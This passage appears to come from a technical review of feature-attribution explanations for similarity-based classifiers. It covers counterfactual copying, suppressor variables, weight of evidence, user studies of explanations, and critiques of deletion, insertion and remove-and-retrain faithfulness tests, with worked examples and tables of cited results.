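3. Copy the example's values into the query one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked feature and skipping features that already match.
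4. Run the classifier after each change, and stop when the label changes.

If the classifier labels the stored example correctly, the method always succeeds, because copying every value turns the query into that example.

Wiratunga and colleagues tested it on a random forest, so the results don't directly concern similarity-based classifiers. They compared it with copying features in random order and with DiCE, which searches for counterfactuals by optimisation. These are the average numbers of features changed, using the query's scores:

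| Dataset | Features | Random order | LIME order | SHAP order | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student activity | 95 | 21.62 | 8.14 | 7.69 | 10.21 |
| Loans | 77 | 21.91 | 6.93 | 6.86 | 2.59 |
| Blood alcohol | 5 | 2.16 | 2.11 | 2.11 | 2.53 |
| Income | 15 | 2.92 | 2.59 | 2.70 | 2.95 |
| Credit cards | 15 | 3.18 | 2.42 | 2.48 | 2.81 |

On the two datasets with many features, ranking by score cut the number of changes by about two thirds compared with random order. This is evidence that the scores identify features that can affect the label. The order hardly mattered on the blood alcohol data. On the loan data, DiCE needed far fewer changes.

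DiCE made larger changes, though. With features scaled from 0 to 1, its changes to a loan application added up to about 2.01, compared with 0.39 for DisCERN using SHAP scores for the stored example. DisCERN's individual changes were probably so small because the stored example was already close to the query. The SHAP scores don't explain it, because the average change per feature was even smaller when features were changed in random order.

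Even exact scores can give a poor order for copying. Suppose $x=(-5,0,2)$, $p=(0,0,0)$ and $n=(1,3,2)$. Splitting the squared margin gives scores of $(11,9,-4)$, so DisCERN would copy feature 1 first. This doesn't change the label, so DisCERN has to copy feature 2 as well. But copying feature 2 alone would have reversed the label, because $(-5,3,2)$ is closer to $n$ (squared distance 36) than to $p$ (squared distance 38). The score measures how much a feature contributes at its current value, but the effect of copying also depends on the value that replaces it.

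## When is a list of feature scores evidence for the prediction?

Suppose a model predicts lung disease from medical records and gives stained fingers a high positive score. A reader might conclude any of the following:

- The model relied on the stains.
- Stained fingers make lung disease more probable.
- Stained fingers cause lung disease.

Smoking stains the fingers and damages the lungs, so stained fingers are evidence of lung disease but don't cause it. Scrubbing off the stains would change the model's prediction without helping the patient.

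Each conclusion needs different evidence. We can test whether the model relied on the stains by changing that entry and running the model again, even if we don't know who is ill. We don't need the model to find out whether people with stains are more likely to be ill, only how often people with and without stains are ill. Showing that the stains cause disease requires an experiment or assumptions about what causes what.

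In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right kind of Shapley value depends on the application, and use credit risk and biological discovery as examples. An applicant who is refused a loan wants to know which entries the bank's model used, while a biologist may care more about which genes are associated with a disease. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a method that estimates scores from the data and the predictions without running the model, so its scores can only be true to the data.

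A single score can also combine a feature's direct effect on the model with its indirect effect through other features that depend on it. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) splits the score into these two parts. If a model used only the number of cigarettes smoked, stained fingers would have an indirect effect but no direct one.

### Features that help only in combination

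Conversely, a model can rely on a feature that has no statistical association with the label. Researchers call such a feature a suppressor variable. For example, the weight of people's clothes may have nothing to do with whether they are overweight. But if they step on the scales fully dressed, subtracting the weight of their clothes gives a better estimate of their body weight.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) studies features of the form $x_1=z+\eta$ and $x_2=\eta$, where $z$ determines the label and $\eta$ is a disturbance. Let $z$ be 1 for heavy people and $-1$ for light ones, and let $\eta$ be the weight of their clothes, all in arbitrary units. The query is a heavy person with clothes of weight 2, so $x=(3,2)$. Suppose the deciding examples are a heavy person in lighter clothes, $p=(2,1)$, and a light person in heavier clothes, $n=(3,4)$.

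Splitting the squared margin gives the reading on the scales a score of $-1$ and the clothes a score of 3. The model did rely on the clothes, because without them $n$ would match the query exactly and the label would flip. But someone who concluded that people in light clothes tend to be heavy would be wrong. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation also give scores to suppressors, because both methods reduce to the model's weights when the model is linear.

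*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically dependent on the label. This requirement would protect the reader from the mistake about clothes. However, *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that checking features one at a time can miss important ones. Suppose a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up, and off otherwise. Knowing the position of one switch may not help us predict whether the lamp is on, but knowing both is enough to be certain. A claim that a feature makes a label more probable therefore has to specify what else we know.

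### When the margin measures evidence

In one case, the scores from splitting the squared margin measure exactly how much each feature favours one class over the other. Suppose that the cases in each class follow a Gaussian distribution centred on its stored example, and that all features are independent and have the same variance $\sigma^2$. The normalising constants cancel when we divide one density by the other, which leaves

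$$\log\frac{p(x\mid +)}{p(x\mid -)}=\frac{\|x-n\|^2-\|x-p\|^2}{2\sigma^2}=\sum_i\frac{s_i}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The left side is the log-likelihood ratio. With a variance of 1, the scores $(9,-1,-1)$ from the three-feature example become $(4.5,-0.5,-0.5)$. These add up to 3.5, and $e^{3.5}$ is about 33, so the query's values are about 33 times as likely in the predicted class as in the other.

The odds of the predicted class are 33 to 1 only if the two classes are equally common. If one patient in 100 has the disease, the odds before looking at the features are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 33 gives 1 to 3, or a probability of 25%.

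The conversion also depends on the variance. With a variance of 4, the same margin gives a ratio of only 2.4. If the variance is 9 for feature 1 and 1 for the others, feature 1's contribution falls to 0.5 and the total becomes $-0.5$, which slightly favours the other class even though the query is still closer to $p$.

It also matters whether the features are independent. If someone accidentally enters feature 1 twice, the copy adds another 4.5, which raises the total to 8 and the ratio to about 2,980, though it contains no new information. Both scores correctly describe the model, because the distance counts the feature twice, but as evidence about the patient they overstate the ratio by a factor of 90.

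A Gaussian support vector machine comes close to this calculation, because its margin multiplied by $\gamma$ is $\log(S_+/S_-)$. This would be a log-likelihood ratio if $S_+$ and $S_-$ were proportional, by the same factor, to the class densities near the query. But training chooses the weights to separate the classes, not to estimate their densities, so there is no reason to expect $S_+/S_-$ to match the likelihood ratio.

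### Weight of evidence

Statisticians have a name for the log-likelihood ratio when they use it this way. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) use the weight of evidence, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Charles Peirce in 1878. The weight of evidence $e$ for a hypothesis $h$ against an alternative $h'$ is the second term on the right of Bayes' rule:

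$$\log\frac{P(h\mid e)}{P(h'\mid e)}=\log\frac{P(h)}{P(h')}+\log\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid h')}.$$

If a fever doubles a patient's odds of having flu, for example, its weight is $\log 2$, however common flu is.

With several features, the exact weight of each one is conditional on the features before it:

$$\log\frac{P(e_i\mid e_1,\dots,e_{i-1},h)}{P(e_i\mid e_1,\dots,e_{i-1},h')}.$$

This handles the copy of feature 1 correctly. Whichever copy comes first gets 4.5, and the other gets 0 because we already know its value. But the scores depend on the order. In the clothes example, the clothes get a weight of 0 if they come first, but are decisive once we know the reading on the scales.

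Naive Bayes treats features as independent within each class, so it leaves out the conditions. The order of the features then makes no difference, but the copy counts in full. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues use this shortcut when estimating the conditional probabilities is too difficult. A weighted version of naive Bayes can reduce the double counting by multiplying each feature's contribution by a learned weight $w_i$. If both copies had a weight of 0.5, the ratio would return to 33.

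Lemaire and Clérot (2026), in *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values*, connect the weighted version to both Shapley values and distances. For two classes, feature $i$ contributes

$$\ell_i(x)=w_i\log\frac{p(x_i\mid +)}{p(x_i\mid -)}$$

to the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. Its Shapley value is $\ell_i(x)-\mu_i$, where $\mu_i$ is the average contribution of that feature in the training data. Since $\mu_i$ is the same for every case, it cancels when we compare two cases. The city-block distance between their lists of Shapley values is therefore identical to the distance between their lists of log-odds contributions.

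The shift does affect how we should read a single list. Suppose a feature contributes $-0.5$ for the query but $-2$ on average. The feature counts against the label, but its Shapley value is $+1.5$ because it does so less than usual.

Lemaire and Clérot also used the distance in a nearest-neighbour classifier with $k=1$, so that cases count as similar if their features provide similar evidence. Its accuracy averaged 83.1% over 12 datasets, compared with 82.6% for an older distance that uses the log-likelihoods of each class separately, but the difference was not statistically significant. The distance is useful for explanation because it has one term per feature, so its margins divide exactly into differences in evidence.

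### What a list has to state

To read a list as evidence, one needs at least the following:

- **Signed scores.** LEAFAGE, a method by Adhikari and colleagues, reports the absolute value of each feature's contribution to a local linear model. A house's age could get a large score whether it raised or lowered the predicted value.
- **A named contrast class.** A fever may favour flu over a cold but not over pneumonia. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues deal with many classes in steps, for example by first explaining why a disease is viral and not bacterial, and then why it is flu and not another viral disease.
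- **A stated reference.** Without it, a reader can't tell whether $+1.5$ means support for the label or only less opposition than average.
- **Scores that add up to a stated quantity.** A score of 9 means one thing in squared distance and another in log-odds. Shortening the list can also mislead. If we showed only weights above 2, the three-feature list would contain just the 4.5 for feature 1, which implies a ratio of 90 instead of 33.
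- **A disclosed constant.** Part of the output may not come from any feature, and that part can decide the label.

A list can meet all five conditions and still be wrong about the evidence. The list with the duplicated feature is an example, if it gives the model's log-odds and includes the constant.

### When the constant decides

The drug study by Mastropietro and colleagues shows how much the constant can matter. They express SVERAD's scores as log-odds using Platt scaling, a fitted curve that converts the support vector machine's output into a probability. The log-odds of that probability are a linear function of the output, so the scores only need rescaling.

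These are the average totals for correctly classified test compounds. Positive numbers favour a prediction of activity, and the randomly chosen compounds count as inactive. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Compounds | Features present | Features absent | Constant | Log-odds | Probability of activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 11.65 | −1.79 | −4.61 | 5.25 | 99.5% |
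| Inactive | 1.46 | −0.008 | −4.61 | −3.16 | 4.1% |

For active compounds, the list explains the prediction well, because the features that are present easily outweigh the constant. For inactive compounds, the scores add up to about 1.45 in favour of activity, which on its own would give an 81% probability that the compound is active. Only the constant, which is the same for every compound, changes the prediction to inactive.

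A chemist who asks why a compound is predicted to be inactive therefore learns only that its features give too little support for activity. This may describe the model accurately, but the list doesn't show which missing features would have changed the prediction.

The constant, $-4.61$, is the model's output for a compound with no similarity to any support vector, which SVERAD uses as its baseline. It is also not a base rate, because it corresponds to a probability of 1%. Half of the compounds in the dataset were active, so the log-odds before looking at any features should be about 0.

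Mastropietro and colleagues contrast this with a random forest, where absent features explained the inactive compounds. The forest's constant was a probability of 0.49, and absent features lowered it by 0.40 on average. They interpret this as a difference between the two models, but at least part of the contrast comes from the reference, the value from which the scores are measured. The forest's scores start from its average prediction for the training compounds, and SVERAD's don't. If we measured the support vector machine's scores from a point halfway between the two groups, about 1.05, an inactive compound's scores would have to add up to about $-4.2$.

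### Do feature lists help readers?

Even a correct list is useful only if people can interpret it. Adhikari and colleagues tested LEAFAGE on people who imagined that they were buying a house. A Gaussian support vector machine predicted whether each house had a high or low value from five features. Participants saw no explanation, a list of feature scores, similar houses from both classes, or both the list and the houses. They rated how well they understood the prediction, and then had to predict what the model would say about another, similar house. These are the average results for the 86 participants who passed the attention checks:

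| Explanation | Felt they understood (1 to 5) | Score for predicting the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.66 | 8.40 |
| Feature list | 3.92 | 7.20 |
| Similar houses | 4.07 | 8.83 |
| Both | 4.13 | 8.56 |

The feature list made people feel that they understood the model better, but they predicted its outputs significantly worse than with no explanation. The other three scores did not differ significantly. People may have done so well without help because they already know that larger houses tend to cost more.

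This is strong evidence against the list participants saw, which gave scores without signs. They complained that they couldn't tell which value of a feature would change the prediction. The result doesn't show how well people would do with a list of signed scores that compared the house with a named example from each class.

People can still misread feature scores that have signs and a clear contrast. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues asked ten machine learning practitioners to use weights of evidence to explain how a model sorted news articles into categories. In the tutorial, seven struggled with the prior probabilities of the classes, and most ignored them or used them incorrectly. Some also confused a negative weight with a negative feature value, and two gave wrong answers as a result. Participants could still answer questions for which the priors mattered, perhaps because the display included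 them.

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people were asked to accept or reject eight loan applications. Some had no AI help, some saw only the AI's prediction, and others also saw similar cases, feature scores, rules or counterfactuals. Feature scores didn't significantly improve accuracy, but with roughly 48 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

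Cau and Spano describe earlier studies with conflicting results. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), similar examples helped people predict incomes when the AI was right, while feature scores tended to make them follow it when it was wrong. In a stock-trading task, however, examples made people rely too much on an AI that was confident but wrong. In a study on predicting reoffending, feature contributions worked well for people who knew something about the subject. The task and the reader's knowledge seem to matter at least as much as the form of the explanation.

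People's impressions are also a poor guide. *EUCA* (2021) describes an experiment with 1,150 people on a drawing website. Similar examples made participants feel that they understood the AI better and think it was more capable, but neither impression shows that they could tell when it was wrong.

### Combining scores with examples

If long lists are confusing and whole examples contain too much information, marking the important features in an example might help. Alike Parts, by Karolczak and Stefanowski, does this for the nearest prototype but doesn't compare the values it marks. For one patient in their diabetes data, it marked glucose as the shared feature, although the patient's value was 102 and the prototype's was 62. A reader could easily think the two patients had similar glucose levels. Showing the difference on each marked feature would prevent this.

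The abstract of an earlier version, *This part looks alike this* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2025), states that the approach improves user comprehension. The 2026 version calls this a hypothesis that still needs testing with people. Its experiments measure how often the nearest prototype has the same label as the forest's prediction, and this measure doesn't depend on the marks. In *Overlooked and Underutilized*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) argue that prototypes suit the way people think and should accompany feature scores, but concede that the cognitive benefits remain largely unproven in applied, high-stress settings.

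Ford and Keane (2025) tested a combination of scores and examples in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*. They showed 98 people handwritten digits in Kannada, a southern Indian script meant to be unfamiliar to them. A neural network had misclassified half of the 36 digits. For each digit, participants saw three training images from the predicted class and judged whether the prediction was right. One group saw the nearest neighbours, and the other saw images selected with the help of LIME and a global measure of feature importance.

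The second group judged 70% of the predictions correctly, compared with 65% for the first, and took about 13 seconds per digit instead of 16. Trust in the system did not differ significantly. Ford and Keane suggest this may be good, since people became better at spotting errors without becoming more trusting.

However, the study ranked the images that helped by comparing each training image with the median image of the predicted class, not with the query. Participants therefore saw typical examples of the class rather than the images most similar to the query. Typical examples make it easier to notice that a digit doesn't belong in the class, but they don't explain why the network put it there. The study also had no group that saw typical images chosen without feature scores, so it can't show whether the scores contributed to the improvement.

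## What does removing the highest-ranked features show?

Researchers can check the scores against the model itself, without asking readers what they learned from them. If a feature supported the label as strongly as its score implies, removing it should weaken the prediction. Several tests measure this effect, but their results depend on how they define removal.

### Deletion, insertion and retraining

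The deletion test, also known as pixel-flipping, works as follows for a single query:

1. Rank the features from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Remove the highest-ranked feature according to a fixed removal rule.
3. Run the model on the altered query and record the output.
4. Remove the next feature as well, and continue until none are left.
5. Average the recorded outputs. This is the area under the deletion curve, and lower is better.

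An average over the removal steps can hide the shape of the curve. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), removing features in the order ranked by integrated gradients made an image classifier's output fall fastest at first, but the fall then stalled.

The insertion test starts from a reference input and restores the query's values one at a time, beginning with the highest-ranked feature. In this test, a larger area under the curve is better. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed both tests for images. Its deletion test sets pixels to a constant instead of blurring them, because a good classifier can often guess the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Its insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image, because an oval patch on a plain background might look like a balloon.

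The deletion and insertion tests can rank explanations differently. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharply focused maps tend to do better at deletion and more spread-out maps at insertion. The paper treats deletion as the better test because the first altered images are still close to the original.

In both tests, the model has to classify inputs unlike those it was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the effect of this by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. A network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the original network failed mainly because it had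 not been trained on images like these.

Their alternative is remove-and-retrain:

1. Compute feature scores for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour. Make further versions of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each version. Hooker and colleagues trained five, to average out chance differences.
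4. Measure accuracy on the altered test images. A steeper fall means a better ranking.
5. Repeat everything with a random ranking for comparison.

Plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than the random ranking. Hooker and colleagues also tried the procedure on synthetic data with 16 features, only four of which were informative, and deliberately ranked the useless ones highest. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it didn't fall until the 12 useless features were gone.

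A retrained network may rely on features that the original ignored, and if two features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that the remove-and-retrain test persistently favours blurry attributions. Rong, Leemann and colleagues showed in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that the shape of the removed area can itself reveal the class. They proposed a correction that needs no retraining.

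For k-nearest neighbours with fixed $k$ and scaling, leaving a feature out of every distance gives the same classifier as retraining without that feature. A deletion test that removes features this way therefore requires no unnatural inputs or further training.

### A benchmark on eleven datasets

Bley and colleagues used a deletion test to compare their propagation method with general-purpose methods. They recorded $+1$ when the altered case kept its original label and $-1$ when it didn't. An area of 0.5 therefore means the label stayed the same after 75% of the removals.

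Removed features were replaced with values drawn from a density estimate, which describes how common different combinations of values are. The draw takes the remaining features into account, so a patient whose weight is removed gets a weight plausible for their height. This avoids many of the unrealistic combinations of values that replacing features with a constant would produce.

For each dataset, they tuned a k-nearest-neighbour classifier and a Gaussian support vector machine by cross-validation. They report setting aside 300 cases per dataset for the explanations, but this can't be right for all eleven, since Breast Cancer has only 286 cases in total and Catalyst has 300. These are the average areas, where lower is better:

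| Dataset | k-NN: occlusion | k-NN: SHAP | k-NN: propagation | SVM: best other method | SVM: propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreastMNIST | 0.718 | 0.728 | 0.267 | 0.185 | 0.040 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.804 | 0.618 | 0.458 | 0.505 | 0.503 |
| Car Evaluation | 0.222 | 0.067 | 0.111 | 0.023 | 0.058 |
| Catalyst | 0.559 | 0.487 | 0.369 | −0.186 | −0.116 |
| Concrete | 0.792 | 0.791 | 0.751 | 0.678 | 0.655 |
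| Diabetes Risk | 0.517 | 0.413 | 0.278 | 0.318 | 0.234 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 0.880 | 0.850 | 0.189 | 0.494 | 0.354 |
| Raisin | 0.705 | 0.632 | 0.623 | 0.601 | 0.611 |
| Real Estate | 0.437 | 0.425 | 0.396 | 0.383 | 0.385 |
| Rice | 0.727 | 0.661 | 0.683 | 0.647 | 0.696 |
| Wine Quality | 0.457 | 0.426 | 0.393 | 0.326 | 0.277 |

For k-nearest neighbours, propagation beat both occlusion and SHAP on nine of the eleven datasets. The largest gap was on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays with 784 pixels each. The label stayed the same after about 59% of the removals in propagation's order, compared with 94% for occlusion and 92.5% for SHAP. But on Raisin and Real Estate, propagation's lead over SHAP was smaller than the largest standard deviation reported for each dataset.

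The test on support vector machines compared propagation with five other methods: gradient times input, integrated gradients, squared gradients, occlusion and SHAP. Propagation came first on six datasets and second on two. Its lead was larger than the reported standard deviation on four: the two image datasets, Diabetes Risk and Wine Quality.

In an ablation study, Bley and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time. They started with gradient times input on the support vector machine's original output, then applied it to the margin, and finally used the full propagation rules. Switching to the margin improved the result on every dataset, and the propagation rules generally improved it further. The gains were largest for strongly curved models. The last step can't have made any difference on Breast Cancer, where $\gamma$ was 0.01, because the recommended settings then reduce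 propagation to gradient times input on the margin.

### Was the comparison fair?

The use of only ten random feature orders could explain much of SHAP's poor result on the images. With seven neighbours, as on PneumoniaMNIST, a unanimous vote can reverse completely in seven changes. A single order might therefore give credit to as few as seven pixels, and ten orders to as few as 70 of the 784. The rest would tie at zero, and the test would remove them in an arbitrary order. SHAP beat propagation most clearly on Car Evaluation, which has only six features.

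Running SHAP with more feature orders would be a useful check, but it would take a lot of computation, since ten orders already require thousands of model evaluations per image. Integrated gradients used ten steps, which may be too few for a support vector machine with a large $\gamma$, whose output can change sharply between steps. The benchmark therefore supports propagation when computation is limited, but it doesn't show that propagation would have outperformed exact Shapley values.

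Also, propagation explained the margin, while the other methods explained the original output. Occlusion and SHAP can use the margin too, and for k-nearest neighbours this would have removed the jumps that make single replacements useless. The ablation compares the two outputs only for gradient times input. The benchmark didn't include a random ranking, so it's hard to tell whether an area of 0.88 is better than chance.

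Bley and colleagues chose propagation's settings on the synthetic datasets described earlier, so the benchmark data did not influence the choice. But they used the same kind of deletion test to choose them, while the other methods kept conventional settings. Some of propagation's advantage could therefore come from tuning for this score.

### The removal rule can decide the result

In the three-feature example, the query is $(1,0,2)$ and feature 1 has a score of 9. Replacing its value with 2.5 lowers the margin from 7 to $-2$ and flips the label. With the same model and explanation, replacing it with 1.5 lowers the margin only to 4, and the label stays the same.

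Drawing the replacement from a density estimate still involves this choice, because the estimate is itself a comparison with stored examples and its width affects the result. The query's remaining two features match $n$ exactly but not $p$, so a value drawn from a density estimate built from these two examples would usually be near $n$'s. With a Gaussian of width 1 around each example, the label flips in about 74% of draws.

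In images, removing a single pixel can have almost no effect when the surrounding pixels largely determine its replacement. An attribution map that scatters its highest scores across the image may then do worse than one that groups them, even if both identify pixels that the model uses.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the removal rule affects comparisons between methods. It applied more than 15 methods to over 2,000 photographs and tried replacing pixels with constants, noise, local averages and other alternatives. In the deletion test, the ranking of the methods changed greatly with the rule. The ranking was much more stable in the insertion test but, worryingly, this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from images that were very unusual for the network. The insertion test therefore mainly rewarded methods for quickly making the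 image recognisable.

They also found that rules that removed more information produced stranger images. To address this trade-off, they propose an image designed to produce no activity in one of the network's last layers. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier has no such layer, and every input has nearest neighbours, so there is no obvious equivalent.

*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher and Vielhaben, 2024) defends the test if it runs in both directions. One run removes the highest-ranked features first, the other removes the lowest-ranked first, and the score is the gap between the two curves. Damage that any removal would cause affects both runs, so it partly cancels. This made the rankings more consistent in their experiments. Picard and colleagues tested more methods and removal rules and found that the rankings still varied.

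### A test that the distance split can't lose

Suppose that removal means leaving a feature out of the distance, and that $p$ and $n$ remain the deciding examples throughout. After we remove a set $S$ of features, the margin is

$$g_S=\sum_{i\notin S}s_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the score from splitting the squared margin. To make the margin as small as possible after $m$ removals, we have to remove the $m$ features with the highest scores. This is exactly the order that the distance split gives, so no other list can do better at any step. The same is true if the test records only the label, because the label depends on the sign of the margin.

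The result is correct, but it tells us nothing that we didn't already know from the formula. With a different removal rule, a different list is guaranteed to win. In the example, the distance split gives $(9,-1,-1)$, while scores measured from a reference of all zeros are $(-6,0,4)$. These are the margins after one, two and three removals:

| Removal rule | Distance split (order 1, 2, 3) | Zero reference (order 3, 2, 1) |
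|---|---|---|
| Leave out of the distance | −2, −1, 0 | 8, 9, 0 |
| Replace with 0 | 13, 13, 9 | 3, 3, 9 |

Each ranking does best when we replace removed features by its own rule. Repeating the test with the lowest-ranked features removed first wouldn't help. If we replace features with 0, the distance split's curve is lower when we remove its lowest-ranked features first than when we remove its highest-ranked first, so its ranking looks backwards.

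*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) states that if a function is a sum of separate terms, one per feature, the best order ranks the features by how much the output changes when each one moves to the test's reference. These changes are also the Shapley values for that reference. The result extends to any increasing function of such a sum, including logistic regression. It doesn't hold in general when features interact, so another ranking can then do better on the test than even exact Shapley values.

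Picard and colleagues prove something similar for linear models. The best methods include gradient times input, occlusion and integrated gradients when the test replaces features with zero, but methods that use the gradient alone are best when it adds random noise instead. The margin between two fixed examples is a linear function of the query, so this instability isn't confined to large neural networks.

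The problem had already come up for distance-based models. Kauffmann and colleagues tested their explanations of k-means clusters by replacing pixels with those of a nearby point on or beyond the cluster's boundary. Two competing methods did better, but both measured contributions from that same point, which Kauffmann and colleagues acknowledged gave those methods an advantage. The density estimate in the later benchmark avoids this problem because none of the methods used that estimate as its reference.

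### When removal changes the neighbours

The guarantee depends on keeping the deciding examples fixed. A real classifier would look for the nearest neighbours again after each removal, and then the distance split can lose. Suppose $k=1$ and the query is $(0,0)$, with one positive example and two negative ones:

| Stored example | Squared distance | Without feature 1 | Without feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
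| Positive, $(1,1)$ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative A, $(3,2)$ | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Negative B, $(0,4)$ | 16 | 16 | 0 |

The closest negative example is A, so the distance split gives feature 1 a score of $9-1=8$ and feature 2 a score of $4-1=3$. But leaving out feature 1 doesn't change the label, while leaving out feature 2 does, because B then matches the query exactly. The scores correctly divide the original margin, but they contain no information about B.

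If we average over both negative examples, feature 1 gets 3.5 and feature 2 gets 9, which is the right order for this test. This fits the finding that propagation did best in deletion tests when it spread the margin over several neighbours. But the averaged scores no longer add up to the margin, so a list can do better in the test while describing the original comparison less exactly.

Keeping the examples fixed after removing a feature tests whether the scores describe the comparison that produced the label. Searching for examples again tests what the classifier would do without the feature, which is more useful to a doctor deciding whether to order a laboratory test. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) draws a similar distinction for language models. Huang and Chan either let the model recompute its attention,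 which controls how it combines information from different words, or keep the attention from the original text.

They also point out that using the scores as probabilities of keeping each word biases the test. A method with higher average scores keeps more words, so it can do well without ranking them better. Their correction rescales the scores so that every method keeps the same expected number of words. The ordinary deletion test doesn't have this problem, because it removes the same number of features for every method at each step.

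### Optimising an explanation for the test

The reference used by an explanation can matter as much as the one used by the test. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, kept integrated gradients the same and changed only its reference. These are averages over three image datasets and two classifiers:

| Reference for integrated gradients | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
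|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0.264 | 0.277 |
| One image of random noise | 0.127 | 0.347 |
| Average over 16 noise images | 0.090 | 0.458 |

Both tests replaced pixels with the average colour of the training images. The noise was centred on mid-grey, which is probably closer to that colour than black is, so some of the improvement may come from a better match with the test. This match probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the noise references also placed the highest scores on the pictured object more often. Kavak and Wachinger use nine measures because they argue that any single one can mislead. They also criticise a competing method for training part of its explanation procedure on the score later used to evaluate it.

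In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) openly optimise for the insertion and deletion curves. They argue that this is the obvious approach if the curves measure something desirable. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second neural network to rank an image's pixels. During training, it keeps a random number of the highest-ranked pixels, alters the rest and rewards rankings that preserve the original prediction. They trained it on 10,000 images and evaluated it on 1,000 others.

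On four image classifiers, the insertion area minus the deletion area averaged 0.494 for Ra-NEM and 0.422 for RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced with the tests. Ra-NEM ranked first on three of the classifiers but fifth on VGG16, where RISE ranked first. So training a network for this score doesn't guarantee the highest score on a new image, because the network has to predict a good ranking without trying out removals on that image.

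Møller and colleagues acknowledge that the removal rule affects the scores, but argue that the ranking of methods can still be stable. They compared Ra-NEM, RISE and integrated gradients on one classifier under three removal rules (noise, zeros and blurring), and Ra-NEM came first each time. However, they had trained Ra-NEM with the same three rules. A rule not used in training would better test whether Ra-NEM had learned which pixels the classifier uses, or only which pixels matter under those three rules.

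## What do known answers, randomisation, stability and agreement show?

Researchers can test feature scores without removing anything from the query. They can compare the scores with a known answer, scramble the model to see whether the scores change, alter the query slightly to see whether the scores stay the same, or compare the scores from two methods.

### Matching digits

Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP, their method for explaining the similarity of two embeddings, on a task where they knew the right explanation in advance:

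1. They wrote a program that takes two random sequences of six digits and counts the matches between them. The matching pairs of digits are the right explanation.
2. They represented each digit by ten numbers, so a sequence became a list of 60. Different digits had correlated representations, which made the task harder.
3. They trained a neural network to give each sequence a 50-dimensional embedding, so that the dot product of two embeddings equals the number of matches. The mean squared error fell to about 0.001.
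4. They explained the network's output with BiLRP and three simpler methods, and combined the scores into a six-by-six table with one entry per pair of digits.
5. They measured the cosine similarity between this table and the right one, where 1 is a perfect match.

The first of the simpler methods multiplies the two input values and squares the result. It never uses the network's output, and its scores didn't distinguish matching digits from others. Squaring the network's second derivatives, which measure how strongly two input values jointly affect its output, did no better. Multiplying the second derivatives by both input values came much closer to the right table but produced some spurious negative scores. This method is BiLRP with $\gamma=0$. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.09 removed most of the negative scores and gave the best match.

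Eberle and colleagues found the value 0.09 on this task. For the image network VGG-16, they used values from 0 to 0.5, depending on the layer, so the digit test doesn't show that those values work.

They argue that the program and the network compute the same function and should therefore have the same explanation. But the low error only shows that the two agree on sequences of valid digits, and many explanation methods also depend on what the network does between those inputs. For example, $x$ and $x^2$ agree whenever $x$ is 0 or 1, yet at $x=1$ gradient times input gives a score of 1 for $x$ and 2 for $x^2$. A poor match with the right table could therefore mean that the method is wrong, or that the network counts matches in another way. A good match is stronger evidence, because a faulty method would have to pick out the right pairs by accident.

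### A model may not use the planted features

The problem is worse if researchers plant informative features in a dataset and assume that a trained model uses them. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with informative objects in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training data using only the objects at the edge. A faithful explanation would have looked wrong to anyone who expected it to highlight the centre.

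Zhang and colleagues therefore set a network's weights by hand. Their 17-layer network counts the pixels of each colour and reports the most common colour, so they know that every pixel in a coloured patch matters equally. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, highlighted the right patches but gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colours. One such failure shows that a method isn't faithful for all networks of this type, though Zhang and colleagues point out that a method could pass the test and still be unfaithful for other networks.

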